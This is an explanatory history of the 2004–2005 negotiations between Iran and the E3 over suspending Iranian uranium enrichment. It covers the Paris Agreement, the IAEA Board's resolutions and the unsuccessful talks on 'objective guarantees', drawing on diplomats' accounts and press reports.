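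Iran had shown the IAEA about 70 newly assembled and tested rotors by mid-August. By 10 October the number had reached 135, which brought the total at Natanz to 1,274, still a small fraction of what the commercial plant was to hold. The IAEA proposed to seal each rotor after testing, but Iran had not accepted this by mid-November. Without seals, ElBaradei told the Board, monitoring of this work "cannot be considered effective". Inspectors could count the rotors they were shown but could not confirm that they stayed in storage between visits. By the autumn Iran was allowing less supervision than it had offered the previous December, when it said the IAEA could fully supervise the storage of any machines it assembled during the suspension.

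### Who broke the February bargain

Iran's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Hamid Reza Asefi, said on 27 June that the Europeans had failed to honour a February agreement to "close our case at the IAEA" in June. A European diplomat told Kerr that Iran's 24 June letter to the E3 tied the decision to the Board's requests about the conversion plant and the heavy water reactor. The February notice had covered neither, so Iran believed it had widened its suspension and received new demands in return. In its 2005 note, Iran complained of "broken promises and expanded requests".

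Two European diplomats denied that any agreement to close the case existed, and said none could have existed because any member of the Board may raise any issue at any time. According to Dawn's *Iran to resume making centrifuge parts*, John Bolton, the US Under Secretary of State for arms control, told lawmakers on 24 June that Iran was breaking the February agreement. He said that Washington had never believed Iran had stopped making parts, and RFE/RL (2004) reported that he called Iran's decision to resume an act of defiance of the IAEA. Ayelet Savyon of the Middle East Media Research Institute, an American group that follows the Iranian press, wrote in *The Iran-E.U. Agreement on Iran's Nuclear Activity* (2004) that the E3 had indeed pledged to have the file closed in June, but that Iranian violations prevented it.

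The wording that Iran itself quoted in 2005 does not support Asefi. It commits the E3 to work for recognition of Iran's efforts and a return to normal reporting, not to close the case. It also reflects poorly on the E3, who had promised to speak up for Iran in June but were the principal drafters of a resolution that criticised it. The resolution credited Iran for access and for the Protocol declarations, but this was limited recognition.

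By June, however, Iran had given the E3 little with which to argue its case. Three firms were still making parts, and inspectors had only just entered the military workshops. Iran had again corrected its account of the P-2, admitting that it had imported magnets for the machine after saying in January that it had obtained no components from abroad. ElBaradei still could not explain the traces of highly enriched uranium. The Board would have had to overlook all of this to return Iran's case to normal handling. Iran was the first to fall short of its commitments and the only party that formally withdrew. It could fairly answer that it had promised to stop its contractors only as far as possible, and that the February bargain had not mentioned UF6.

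The two sides also seem to have expected different outcomes from the suspension. Another European diplomat told Kerr that in October 2003 Iran had accepted an unwritten "understanding" that it would eventually dismantle its fuel plants in exchange for guaranteed supplies of foreign fuel. Rouhani and Mousavian had told Iranians the opposite, and the Tehran statement does not mention such an understanding. But if European officials believed in it, they would have seen each widening of the suspension as a step towards ending enrichment permanently, while Iran saw the same steps as concessions that should have settled the matter.

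### Thirty-seven tonnes of yellowcake

Iran moved to a much larger trial at Isfahan. In mid-August it notified the IAEA that a hot test would begin on 19 August. It assigned 37 tonnes of yellowcake to the test, roughly a sixth of what the plant was designed to convert in a year. Iran intended to turn the material into UF6, according to Mail & Guardian's *Iran says it will resume uranium processing* (2004). RFE/RL (2004) reported that Bolton expressed concern.

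The work had not gone that far by the autumn. The operator said that by 14 October it had fed in 22.5 tonnes of the yellowcake and obtained about 2 tonnes of UF4, with most of the rest in intermediate products and waste. Inspectors saw no sign of UF6 from this run, but they found that five of the ten cells for producing fluorine, which turns UF4 into UF6, were in place and that one was ready to operate.

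When the Board met on 13 September, ElBaradei appealed to Iran to suspend enrichment at least temporarily. An Iranian envoy told reporters that his country had a legal right to enrich (Smith, 2004, *Iran Defiant on Uranium Enrichment Suspension*, Voice of America).

On 18 September the Board said that it "deeply regretted" how far the suspension had fallen short of the IAEA's understanding of its scope, and that Iran had since reversed part of it. The Board considered it necessary for Iran to stop immediately all making and importing of centrifuge parts, all assembly and testing of centrifuges, and all output of feed material, whether from "tests or production" at Isfahan. The Board thus rejected the distinction between tests and production that Iran had relied on in May. Its request to stop all manufacture of parts also made no exception for existing contracts.

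The Board also asked ElBaradei to report, before its meeting on 25 November, everything the IAEA had learned about the Iranian programme since September 2002. Savyon read the resolution as an ultimatum that threatened referral to the Security Council if Iran did not comply. The IAEA's summary mentions no automatic referral, but a referral would have needed a complete record of Iran's breaches. Ten days before the meeting, Iran agreed with the E3 in Paris to suspend a list of activities. The list was worded much like the Board's, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran Agrees to Temporarily Suspend Uranium-Enrichment Program* noted, and this time it named conversion tests.

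## The Paris Agreement of November 2004

In September the Board had said it would decide at its November meeting whether to take further steps on Iran, which left Iran and the E3 about ten weeks to reach a deal. The E3 put a proposal to Iranian officials in Vienna on 21 October. A European diplomat described it as a clear choice, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran Considers EU Compromise Proposal* (2004). If Iran refused, the three governments would support referring it to the Security Council, which they had opposed a year earlier.

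### The October proposal

Under the proposal, Iran would suspend the centrifuge work named in the September resolution and stop running its conversion plant until the two sides reached a long-term agreement. In return, the Europeans would guarantee Iran access to reactor fuel from abroad and support its efforts to acquire a light-water research reactor to replace the heavy-water reactor it planned at Arak. They would also resume trade talks and back Russia's nuclear cooperation with Iran. DW's *Iran Will Consider EU Nuclear Offer* quoted a confidential paper in which the E3 promised to keep treating the People's Mojahedin (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition group, as a terrorist organisation.

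The Europeans wanted the long-term agreement to end enrichment in Iran permanently. *Tehran Agrees to Nuclear Freeze* (Traynor and Naji, 2004) quotes a European text under which Iran would "cease to develop or operate" any facility able to produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium used in bombs.

On 24 October Asefi, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the proposal preliminary and unbalanced. According to Iran Watch's *Iran Seeks Assurance from Europeans on Nuclear Proposal* (2004), he complained that the Europeans had not honoured the commitments they made in Tehran in 2003 and said they would have to give some assurance of keeping their promises this time. Hossein Mousavian, who led Iran's delegation to the IAEA, wanted more specific incentives and a "clear timetable". He also feared that if Iran went beyond its legal obligations, there would be no limit to European demands.

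Iran's negotiators were under pressure at home as well. Parliament had refused in September to ratify the Additional Protocol, and at the start of November it rushed through a bill requiring the government to continue enrichment. One member of parliament complained that the Europeans had advanced on every front while Iran retreated. But Iran's position abroad was improving, because the Chinese foreign minister, Li Zhaoxing, told Iranian leaders in Tehran that China would oppose a referral.

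### The argument over duration

The main dispute was over how long the halt would last. The Europeans had been asking for an "indefinite" suspension, and Iran objected that this would call its right to enrich into question. On 2 November diplomats in Vienna said that the E3's new written offer no longer used the word. It required the suspension to last until the two sides finished negotiating the long-term status of Iran's programme. Two Western diplomats said that the new wording avoided the question, according to Dawn's *Iran* (2004). Mousavian said the same day that Iran could agree to six months.

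Negotiators met in Paris that weekend and reached provisional terms, which Iran's leaders still had to approve. On 11 November Iran counter-proposed a six-month suspension of limited scope. The E3 replied on 14 November that they wanted a complete halt with no fixed end, and a diplomat quoted in IRNA's *EU 3 gives answer to Iran on uranium enrichment* (2004) expected Iran's answer the next day. But Iran notified ElBaradei of its acceptance that same day, and the agreement is dated 15 November. Under its terms, Iran would maintain the suspension "while negotiations proceed" on a long-term settlement that both sides could accept.

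The E3 had already proposed in October that the halt last until a long-term agreement, so dropping the word "indefinite" changed little of what they had sought on duration. Savyon judged that they had given in to Iran because the agreement contains no indefinite halt, but Iran did not get the six-month limit it wanted either. The larger European concession was on the outcome, since the agreement omitted the demand that Iran "cease" its fuel work. Instead, the long-term arrangements were to provide "objective guarantees" that the programme was exclusively peaceful, a phrase that the parties left undefined and argued over throughout the following spring.

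Rouhani and his colleagues presented the duration clause to Iranians as a short commitment. Rouhani said that the negotiations would take "a few months" and that there was "no talk of years". Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president who was still one of the most powerful men in Tehran, put the maximum at six months in a sermon on 3 December. The Europeans did not contradict this timetable at first. A senior EU diplomat told RFE/RL that a final deal was expected within three months.

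The word "proceed" was ambiguous too. It could mean that talks were still taking place or that they were making progress. Sirus Naseri, one of the Iranian negotiators, took the second meaning when he said that the suspension would "continue while negotiations move forward" and that the Europeans now had to start delivering. Rouhani said that if the talks reached a dead end, Iran would no longer be committed. The agreement did not specify who would decide when that had happened. It also gave the two sides opposite interests in the pace of the talks, because every month of negotiation prolonged the halt that the E3 wanted and Iran hoped to end.

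In Paris, Iran accepted one constraint that it had avoided in 2003, when Rouhani told reporters that the length of the suspension depended on Iran alone. The parties agreed that sustaining the suspension would be "essential for the continuation of the overall process". Iran could still restart its plants at any time, but it would then lose the negotiations and whatever it hoped to gain from them.

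### The list of activities

The four governments asked the IAEA to circulate the agreement to all its member states, and the full text appears in the IAEA's *Communication dated 26 November 2004 received from the Permanent Representatives of France* (2004). Iran decided "on a voluntary basis, to continue and extend its suspension" to all enrichment-related and reprocessing activities, and specifically to:

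- making or importing gas centrifuges and their components;
- assembling, installing, testing or operating centrifuges;
- any work to separate plutonium, or to build or run an installation for that purpose;
- "all tests or production at any uranium conversion installation".

This list replaced the phrase "as defined by the IAEA", which had caused the quarrels of 2004. The EU diplomat who spoke to RFE/RL said the new deal "fills out" the Tehran statement, which had left enrichment largely undefined. *IAEA Board Welcomes EU-Iran Agreement*, an analysis by Crail and Lorenzo Sobrado for a non-proliferation research centre, also traces the list to the E3's bad experience with the first text.

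Each item ruled out an argument that Iran had used. Iran had said in May that making UF6 in a trial run was testing, so the negotiators named both tests and production. In February it had promised to stop its contractors "to the furthest extent possible", and the new text had no such qualification. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the conversion clause went beyond even the Board's September request, which had asked Iran only to stop producing feed material for centrifuges. The Paris text also required Iran to stop making UF4 at Isfahan, along with the earlier products that the IAEA had not objected to in the spring.

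The negotiators left out research and development, which Iran had claimed in May was exempt, and the heavy water reactor at Arak, which the Board had asked Iran to reconsider in June and September. The clause on plutonium covered the separation plant but not a reactor that would produce the plutonium. Crail and Lorenzo Sobrado worried that Iran might enrich uranium by another method while claiming to comply, because the listed activities concerned only gas centrifuges. That risk was smaller than they suggested, since the agreement suspended "all" enrichment-related activities before listing particular ones, and "all" includes laser enrichment.

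The parties also set a deadline for the suspension, which the ministers in Tehran had failed to do. It had to be in place early enough for the IAEA to confirm it before the November Board meeting. Iran agreed to invite the IAEA to "verify and monitor" the suspension, whereas in 2003 it had not invited inspectors until three weeks after the joint statement.

The Paris Agreement gave Iran the wording it had long wanted on the suspension's legal status. The E3 recognised the suspension as "a voluntary confidence building measure and not a legal obligation", whereas in the Tehran statement only Iran had called it voluntary. The E3 conceded this in exchange for a complete halt, and the concession weakened their position when Iran restarted conversion the following August.

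### What Iran received

The E3 recognised Iran's rights under the NPT "without discrimination", so long as Iran exercised them "in conformity with its obligations under the Treaty". "Without discrimination" comes from Article IV, and Iran could take it to mean that it was as free to enrich as any other member. But the E3 had broadened the condition in Article IV, which mentions only the articles on weapons, to cover all of Iran's treaty obligations, including the safeguards that it had breached. Neither side had to give up its view of whether Iran currently had a right to enrich.

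The E3 also promised to support ElBaradei in reporting to the Board "as he considers appropriate", as part of ordinary safeguards work. This would end the series of special reports, which Iran had wanted since the Brussels understanding of February. A European diplomat told the Arms Control Association that the change might make little practical difference, because the Europeans still expected ElBaradei to report regularly.

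The agreement also made economic promises. Once inspectors had verified the suspension, the European Union would resume negotiations with Iran on a trade and cooperation agreement. The E3 would "actively support" the opening of talks on Iran's accession to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which required Washington's consent because the WTO decides by consensus. When the Europeans raised the matter there in December, the American delegation said it was not ready, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran-EU Nuclear Negotiations Begin*. The E3 fulfilled a smaller promise quickly, and by 12 December Iran had been invited to join an IAEA expert group studying whether countries could share fuel plants.

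Most of the larger benefits were left for negotiation. A steering committee would meet in the first half of December and set up three working groups:

- one on political and security issues;
- one on technology and cooperation;
- one on nuclear issues.

The committee would meet again within three months to hear the working groups' progress and to move ahead with any projects that could start before a full agreement. The text came no closer to setting a deadline. The final agreement was to contain "firm guarantees" on nuclear, technological and economic cooperation and "firm commitments on security issues". The diplomat who spoke to the Arms Control Association said these might include guaranteed reactor fuel, investment in oil and gas, better transport links and assurances about Iran's security. The October offer had explicitly included the fuel supply and the research reactor, but the Paris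 text covered them only in general terms. Iran therefore stopped its plants at once in return for talks about benefits that had yet to be specified.

In one paragraph, the parties agreed to combat terrorism, including the activities of Al Qa'ida and the MEK, "irrespective of progress on the nuclear issue". The European commitment to act against the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, would therefore stand even if the nuclear talks failed.

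As in 2003, the most valuable part of the agreement for Tehran was an unwritten assurance about the Security Council. A diplomat cited by RFE/RL said that the E3 had committed to keeping the case out of the Council, and a source cited by the Arms Control Association said that they would not support a referral as long as the suspension held. However, Jack Straw said on 22 November that the Europeans reserved the right to support one.

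### Eight days, and 3.5 tonnes of gas

Iran invited the IAEA to verify the suspension from 22 November, eight days after its letter to ElBaradei. The conversion plant at Isfahan kept running in the meantime. Inspectors who visited in October had seen no sign of UF6 from the large trial begun in August. *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* (2004) reported that Iran had produced 3.5 tonnes of UF6 by the time the suspension took effect. That was about 80 times the output of the spring test. Iran had also assembled more rotors.

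Crail and Lorenzo Sobrado mention press reports that Iran had rushed to convert 22 tons of uranium into UF6 before the deadline. ElBaradei's much lower figure of 3.5 tonnes is more reliable, since his inspectors had access to the plant and put the material under seal or surveillance. The press may have confused the UF6 with the 22.5 tonnes of yellowcake that operators had fed into the process by mid-October. The 3.5 tonnes was a modest amount in military terms. It contained about 17 kg of uranium-235, and the IAEA's yardstick for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Making the gas did not break the Paris Agreement, because the halt only had to be in place before the Board met. But Iran had ignored the Board's September request to stop immediately, and had chosen to get as much as possible out of the plant before the new terms applied.

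By 25 November, inspectors had placed the UF6 production process under seals and surveillance, confirmed that the declared workshops had stopped making centrifuge parts, and secured the essential equipment there. Iran also let them seal its essential centrifuge components by 24 November, apart from one group described below. Earlier that autumn, it had refused to let them seal newly assembled rotors.

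Some uranium in intermediate forms was still inside the plant at Isfahan. Iran had told ElBaradei that it would bring this material to "a safe, secure and stable state, not beyond UF4". Operators expected to need about a month to clean out the equipment. Inspectors would seal the material as it came out and then take a full inventory. As in the spring, inspectors could check only the workshops that Iran had declared.

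### The 20 sets of components

In letters dated 21 and 24 November, Iran wrote that it would use "up to 20 sets" of centrifuge components for research and development. It offered to give inspectors the parts' identification numbers and access to them on request, and said that it did not intend to use nuclear material in the tests. The number was small compared with the 1,274 rotors that Iran had assembled at Natanz by October. But accepting the request would mean accepting that a suspension of "all" enrichment-related activities left room for research, the kind of exception that had led to the collapse of the previous suspension. The agreement expressly listed centrifuge testing, with or without uranium, among the activities to stop.

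The Board opened its meeting on 25 November and adjourned the next day without a decision to let the Europeans and Iranians negotiate over the weekend. On 28 November Iran wrote to ElBaradei that it "will not conduct any testing of these sets of components" and would permit the IAEA to place them under surveillance. Inspectors installed cameras the following day. ElBaradei told the Board that all the measures needed to verify the suspension were then in place (*Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*, 2004).

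Iran had won the use of cameras instead of seals. Seals would have kept the parts out of reach, because inspectors could tell whether anyone had opened a container. With cameras, Iranian engineers could have handled the parts, but the IAEA would have had a record of it. ElBaradei described sets of components, not working machines, and quoted Iran's written promise not to test them. His account does not support Savyon's claim in December that the sets "continue to function" under the cameras. Savyon had better grounds for noting that Rouhani still maintained that the suspension "does not and will not include research activity" and that the Europeans did not publicly contradict him.

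Iran may have made the demand to bargain for something else. Gary Samore, a non-proliferation expert at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, called it a "negotiating gambit" meant to score points before the next round of talks. The Los Angeles Times article *Iran Drops Key Demand, Agrees to Suspend Nuclear Enrichment* carried an Associated Press report that Iran might have traded the demand for softer wording in the Board's resolution. The final resolution was softer than the draft, though Iran had been pressing for some of the changes before the weekend.

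### The Board's resolution of 29 November

The E3 wrote the draft resolution. An Iranian blogger reposted a 24 November version from an Iranian news site in *The trio's draft resolution* (Brooding Persian, 2004). Savyon counted four drafts, so this one may not include everything the Europeans first wanted. The text the Board adopted differs from it on several points.

| Subject | Draft of 24 November | Resolution of 29 November |
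|---|---|---|
| Status of the suspension | "confidence-building measure" | "voluntary, non-legally-binding, confidence building measure" |
| Request to Iran | To "sustain this suspension" | No direct request |
| If Iran breaks it | ElBaradei to "report immediately to the Board" | ElBaradei to "inform Board members" |
| Inspectors' access | "unrestricted access to all sites" | Any access needed "in accordance with the Additional Protocol" |
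| Ratification of the Protocol | "without delay" | "soon" |

Mousavian called the resolution the "most positive" since the crisis began. In IRNA's *Iran says has clinched 'most positive' UN nuclear deal ever*, he listed the wording on the suspension's voluntary status and the removal of "unrestricted access" among Iran's gains. The access clause mattered because of sites such as Parchin, a military complex that the IAEA had asked to visit and the Americans suspected of weapons work. Even under the Additional Protocol, inspectors have limited rights at military sites. Mousavian also claimed that the Board had taken Iran off its agenda. The Board had not decided this, but it had asked ElBaradei to report "as appropriate" rather than before its next meeting, and it had dropped the phrase "remain seized with the matter", which it had used in its earlier resolutions.

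The Board described the suspension as non-binding and, in the same sentence, as "essential to addressing outstanding issues". The Board could not oblige Iran to stop enriching, and the E3 and Iran had agreed that Iran had no legal duty to stop. But it told Iran that the IAEA's investigation could not conclude satisfactorily if Iran ended the suspension. The Arms Control Association read this as an implied threat of referral. The threat was weaker than the trigger mechanism in the Board's resolution of November 2003.

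American officials had asked for a "hard trigger", meaning stated consequences if Iran broke the agreement, but one European diplomat said other Board members would not have accepted all of Washington's demands. The United States let the resolution pass without a vote and put its objections on record. Jackie Sanders, head of the American delegation, told the Board that any member of the United Nations could bring a threat to peace before the Security Council and that Washington reserved all its options, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Says Iran Deal Is Not Reassuring*. The Americans also called it "essential" that ElBaradei report on Iran before the Board's next regular meeting, which the resolution had left to his judgment.

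## The 2005 talks on objective guarantees

Ministers from both sides opened the long-term talks in Brussels on 13 December 2004, and the three working groups named in the Paris Agreement then negotiated the details. The nuclear group had the hardest task, which was to agree on what would count as "objective guarantees" that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful. The Paris Agreement required any final agreement to provide these guarantees.

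The other two groups made some headway. On 17 January Iran gave the political and security group a paper on mutual commitments, which appears in the Arms Control Association's *Official Proposals on the Iranian Nuclear Issue, 2003-2013* (2023). Iran offered to renounce weapons of mass destruction and to work with the Europeans against terrorism. In return it wanted them to reject any attack on its nuclear sites and to lift restrictions on selling it conventional arms and goods with both civil and military uses. By March, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Offer Fails to End EU-Iran Impasse*, the E3 had reported "some common ground" on terrorism and drug trafficking and had offered technical help with Iran's application to the World Trade Organization.

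The Europeans also wanted to send experts to Iran to discuss the light-water research reactor they had offered in October. Iran signalled that it might receive them but did not agree to give up its heavy-water reactor in exchange. The Taipei Times reported that the E3 could not have supplied the light-water reactor alone, because American restrictions covered some of the technology.

### Two readings of the phrase

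The E3 considered a guarantee adequate only if Iran made no fissile material, which meant permanently giving up enrichment and reprocessing. Iran expected to run an enrichment plant and understood the guarantees as limits on the plant, verified by inspectors.

Iran's best argument came from the Paris Agreement, in which the E3 had recognised Iran's treaty rights "without discrimination", called the suspension a voluntary confidence-building measure, and dropped the demand that Iran "cease" its fuel work. A permanent halt would turn the temporary measure into the final settlement. It would also deny Iran the fuel work that other states without nuclear weapons already did, and Iranian negotiators pointed to Japan and Germany as their model. *Head of Iranian Nuclear Negotiating Team Sirus Nasseri* (Savyon, 2005) reports that President Khatami called the European demand "a blatant breach" of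 the agreement.

Mousavian added that Iran had already given four guarantees by joining the NPT, concluding its Safeguards Agreement, signing the Additional Protocol and cooperating openly with inspectors. This argument was weaker because Iran had breached the Safeguards Agreement for years and its parliament had not yet ratified the Protocol.

The E3 pointed out that Iran had concealed its centrifuge work for 18 years and that the IAEA could not yet rule out other hidden work. Inspectors can watch a declared plant, but its operators learn how to run another one elsewhere. A State Department official told Arms Control Today that even a small monitored plant would cause concern for this reason. Washington believed that Iran had not yet mastered making centrifuge feed or running the machines for long periods, so a permitted plant would teach it the skills it lacked. François Nicoullaud, the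 French ambassador in Tehran, gave a wider reason. In early April, an Iranian newspaper quoted him as saying that the decision on Iran would be a model for other countries.

Khatami's charge of a breach went too far. The Paris Agreement left the outcome open, and "Iran's nuclear programme" could mean reactors running on imported fuel, which would need guarantees too. Iran also knew what the Europeans wanted, because they had asked in October for a permanent end to enrichment. BASIC points out that the legal duty to negotiate in good faith requires the parties to negotiate honestly but does not require any particular result. Iran had better grounds for complaining about how the E3 handled its proposals that spring.

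In one of these proposals, Iran suggested that the two sides ask the IAEA to work out technical, legal and monitoring arrangements for an Iranian enrichment plant. These arrangements would then serve as the objective guarantees. In its note of August 2005, which the IAEA circulated, Iran wrote that one of the European parties accepted this but that the three governments could not agree. Although the IAEA was a neutral body, the proposal would have decided the main question in Iran's favour, because it assumed that Iran would enrich uranium.

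### Washington's offer

The United States took no part in the talks, although it could block some of what the Europeans had promised. It had repeatedly stopped Iran from opening negotiations to join the World Trade Organization, and European firms needed American licences to sell Iran certain aircraft parts. President Bush discussed Iran with European leaders on a trip in February. On 11 March his new Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice, announced that Washington would drop its objection to Iran's application and would consider licences for civil aircraft parts case by case (Rice, 2005, *U.S. Support for the EU-3*). Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, said that the Europeans had asked for these incentives. In an interview the same day, published by the U.S. State Department, Rice said that "the issue here is supporting the European diplomacy".

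In return, Washington expected the Europeans to back a referral to the Security Council if the talks failed. The three foreign ministers and Javier Solana, the EU's foreign policy chief, had committed to this in a 10 March letter to Luxembourg, which held the EU presidency. Arms Control Today judged that the letter only restated European policy, but did so more explicitly than any earlier public written statement.

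Accounts differ on when the E3 would support referring Iran to the Security Council. According to *EU-3 Say Iran To Be Referred To UN If Resumes Enrichment* (2005), they would do so if Iran resumed enrichment or breached its nuclear commitments. RFE/RL, citing American newspapers, reported that they would do so if the talks failed. The difference mattered to Iran because, if failed talks were enough, refusing a permanent halt could lead to referral even while its plants stayed shut.

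The United States still wanted Iran to end enrichment. RFE/RL reported that the incentives would take effect only if Iran agreed to a permanent halt, though Rice's announcement did not include that condition. State Department and White House spokesmen would not say whether the United States would support a European deal that left Iran with some enrichment.

Iranian officials dismissed the offer, saying that Iran was entitled to join the trade body anyway and that nobody should ever have restricted sales of civil aircraft parts. The Foreign Ministry spokesman said that "no pressure, bribe, or threat" would make Iran give up its programme, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Snubs U.S. Nukes Incentives* (2005). Mousavian wanted larger steps, such as lifting sanctions and releasing Iranian assets frozen in American banks.

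Sirus Naseri was more worried than these replies suggest. He told Iranian television that the European offer might become so good that refusing it would look like evidence that Iran wanted nuclear weapons. He also suspected that the Europeans had made a deal with Washington that they would not admit to.

### The package of 23 March

The steering committee that supervised the working groups met on 23 March at the French Foreign Ministry in Paris, with Mohammad Javad Zarif leading the Iranian side. In a joint communique the E3 and Iran (2005) reported only that Iran had presented "certain ideas" and that the nuclear group would meet again soon. Iran gave a fuller summary in its August note, where it said that independent scientists and observers in the United States and Europe had suggested the measures. On the nuclear side, Iran would:

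- enrich uranium only to the low level that reactor fuel requires;
- limit the programme to the "contingency fuel requirements" of its power reactors, apparently meaning a reserve in case foreign suppliers failed;
- turn all enriched uranium into fuel rods immediately;
- leave the plutonium in its spent fuel by not reprocessing it;
- start in phases, beginning with the least sensitive work and moving to enrichment as confidence grew;
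- accept the continuous presence of IAEA inspectors at its conversion and enrichment plants.

Iran also offered to keep applying the Additional Protocol, to ban nuclear weapons permanently in national law, and to tighten its export controls. In exchange, according to the Arms Control Association, Iran wanted guaranteed access to advanced nuclear technology, European contracts to build nuclear power plants in Iran, and an EU declaration that Iran was a major source of energy for Europe. It also wanted normal treatment under the export controls of the G8, the group of leading industrial states.

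The commitment on fuel rods was the most valuable to the Europeans. Stored enriched gas could go straight back into the centrifuges, so a large stock would considerably shorten the time needed to make a bomb. To use uranium from finished rods, Iran would first have to dissolve the fuel and convert it back into gas, which would take time and be hard to hide from resident inspectors. But Iran could not yet make fuel rods, as IPS's *U.S. Rejected 2005 Iranian Offer Ensuring No Nuclear Weapons* (2012) points out. It would have had to send the uranium abroad or bring in foreign help, and Iran's summary mentions neither.

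The package did least to guard against secret plants, the Europeans' main worry. The permanent inspectors would be at the conversion and enrichment plants but not at the workshops that made centrifuges, which the IAEA had found hard to check in 2004. Iran offered "intrusive IAEA access" to other facilities, according to Arms Control Today, but apparently gave no details.

The E3 set out their own objection in an August memorandum, which the IAEA (2005) circulated to its Board. They wrote that Iran's proposals assumed an early return to making fissile material "without a comprehensible explanation of the civilian use". Russia had committed to supplying fuel for the lifetime of any reactor it built in Iran, including the one under construction at Bushehr. Iran answered that foreign suppliers had cancelled contracts and withheld material it had paid for. This gave Iran a reason to want a fuel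 reserve, but it could have bought one instead of enriching uranium itself.

### How many centrifuges

Iran's summary of the March package does not specify the number of centrifuges, and the figures reported that spring varied widely. Two days after the Paris meeting, *EU Studies Tehran's N-Proposal* (Adler, 2005) described a pilot plant that experts expected to hold between 500 and 2,000 centrifuges. German and Iranian newspapers then reported 500 centrifuges, enriching to 5.3 per cent. Mousavian called these reports baseless on 6 April. A State Department official and a European diplomat told Arms Control Today that Iran had informally proposed about 3,000.

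Iran put that number in writing on 29 April, at an informal meeting of the steering committee. *Iran Offer at Informal Steering Committee Meeting* (Lewis, 2005) describes the document, under which Iran would resume conversion and operate some 3,000 centrifuges under IAEA surveillance. The Arms Control Association lists a further six-month suspension of enrichment among the terms, so Iran apparently meant to restart conversion well before it ran the centrifuges. Iran most likely mentioned 3,000 in conversation in March and committed itself to the figure five weeks later. Mousavian's denial fits this, since he rejected only the report of 500.

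The 3,000 machines in the offer were few compared with the 50,000 or so planned for Natanz, but far more than the single cascade of 164 that Iran had. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that studies nuclear programmes, argued against the offer in *Iran Proposal to the EU Falls Far Short of an Acceptable Agreement* (2005). It noted that 3,000 was the size of one "block", the basic unit of the commercial plant, and that running one would give Iran the experience it needed to run the rest. The block could make two to three tonnes of reactor fuel material a year, while Bushehr would need 25. If Iran reset the same machines to make weapons-grade uranium, they could produce enough for two or three bombs a year, and inspectors would notice but could not stop it.

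The value of the safeguards in the package depended partly on how long Iran would need to make a bomb. At a rate of two or three bombs a year, the first would take four to six months, provided that Iran had no stock of enriched gas to start from. Peter Jenkins, the British ambassador to the IAEA from 2001 to 2006, later argued in Diplomatic Courier's *Nuclear Security and Iran* that this would leave time for diplomacy, then for heavier political and economic penalties, and finally for the UN to consider force. He favoured letting Iran enrich under intrusive monitoring because he thought Western security did not require it to give up its plants. But his argument covers only the plants that inspectors know about.

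### Why the Europeans did not take it up

Jenkins, who was in the British delegation in Paris on 23 March, recalled that the Europeans asked for a break, discussed the package among themselves, and told the Iranians that they needed more time. A week later European diplomats promised a reply "within the next few weeks", according to Beatty (2005). The Europeans never explored the offer further, and the participants have since given different reasons why.

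According to IPS, Mousavian writes in his 2012 memoir that France and Germany were ready to negotiate on the proposal but that Britain blocked it at American insistence. He recounts that Nicoullaud told him on 12 April that the United States considered enrichment in Iran "a red line which the EU cannot cross".

Jenkins gave the journalist Gareth Porter, who wrote the IPS report, a more mixed account. "All of us were impressed by the proposal," he said, but he knew that his government would accept nothing that let Iran resume enrichment. He described this as a British aim and said London would not have allowed Iran even 20 centrifuges for research, because Britain had mastered the technology with fewer. The Europeans also thought that Iran's refusal to stop was an opening position, and that incentives and the threat of the Security Council would make it give way.

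Jenkins's own writing supports his account of European aims and does not mention an American veto on the March package. In *Tale of a Missed Opportunity*, he writes that the E3 wanted the suspension to last indefinitely. He describes their "inability" to accept limited enrichment in 2005 as a missed opportunity that others regret. He says his own regret is that nobody thought in the autumn of 2003 to make the suspension last until the IAEA had finished verifying Iran's programme under the Additional Protocol. But the Board had asked for something close to this that September, and the ministers left it out of the Tehran statement. Such a test would have given "objective" a meaning that neither side controlled. Jenkins admits that the IAEA would have refused to say how many years it needed.

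The account of Nicoullaud's conversation on 12 April comes from Mousavian. Nicoullaud and five other former European ambassadors to Iran later signed a statement, quoted by IPS, saying that Iran had been ready to discuss a ceiling on its centrifuges and to keep enrichment far below weapons levels, but that "the Europeans and the Americans" wanted it to abandon enrichment entirely. The statement divides responsibility more evenly than the remark about a red line does.

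Jack Straw's account was closer to Mousavian's. He told BBC radio in 2013 that the two sides could have settled the dispute in 2005 "had it not been for major problems within the US administration", according to openDemocracy's *US scuppered deal with Iran in 2005, says then British Foreign Minister*. Straw was responsible for the British policy that Jenkins described, so he had a reason to blame Washington. Mousavian had a reason to show that his team had come close to a deal, because the next Iranian government arrested him on espionage charges in 2007.

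American opposition would probably have defeated any compromise the Europeans reached, but the British government wanted the same outcome as Washington and did not need American pressure to reject the package. The evidence that France and Germany were more flexible comes mainly from Iranian sources, including the claim in the August note that one European party had accepted the idea of involving the IAEA. On the day of the Paris meeting, a European participant told reporters that "we are no further forward on this issue".

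Iran's complaint of European bad faith is strongest here. The Europeans said they needed time to consider the package, but at least one of their ambassadors, Jenkins, believed it could not succeed. "I knew in my heart of hearts that this was a waste of time," he recalled. Each month of talks also kept Iran's plants shut, so the Iranians had reason to suspect that the Europeans were stalling.

### From Mousavian's last plan to Geneva

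According to Mousavian, Khamenei read the minutes of the meeting with Nicoullaud and told Rouhani to restart the conversion plant at Isfahan. Meanwhile, Mousavian visited the European capitals with another plan, which Iran's leaders had not yet approved. Under this plan, Iran would reopen Isfahan and export its product to an agreed country in exchange for yellowcake. Later it would run some 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz and export all the enriched uranium. Negotiations on a final settlement would continue for no more than a year.

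Exporting the enriched uranium would have removed the stock more completely than making it into fuel rods, and Iran would no longer have needed to make the rods itself. The plan did not address the experience Iran would gain. Mousavian's German counterpart, Michael Schaefer, encouraged him, and a senior French official said everything depended on the British. John Sawers, the political director of the British Foreign Office, told Mousavian that the Bush administration would never tolerate "even one centrifuge" in Iran. Rouhani then reported that Iran's leaders had accepted the plan on three conditions: at least 3,000 centrifuges, the one-year limit, and European agreement before the Iranian presidential election in June.

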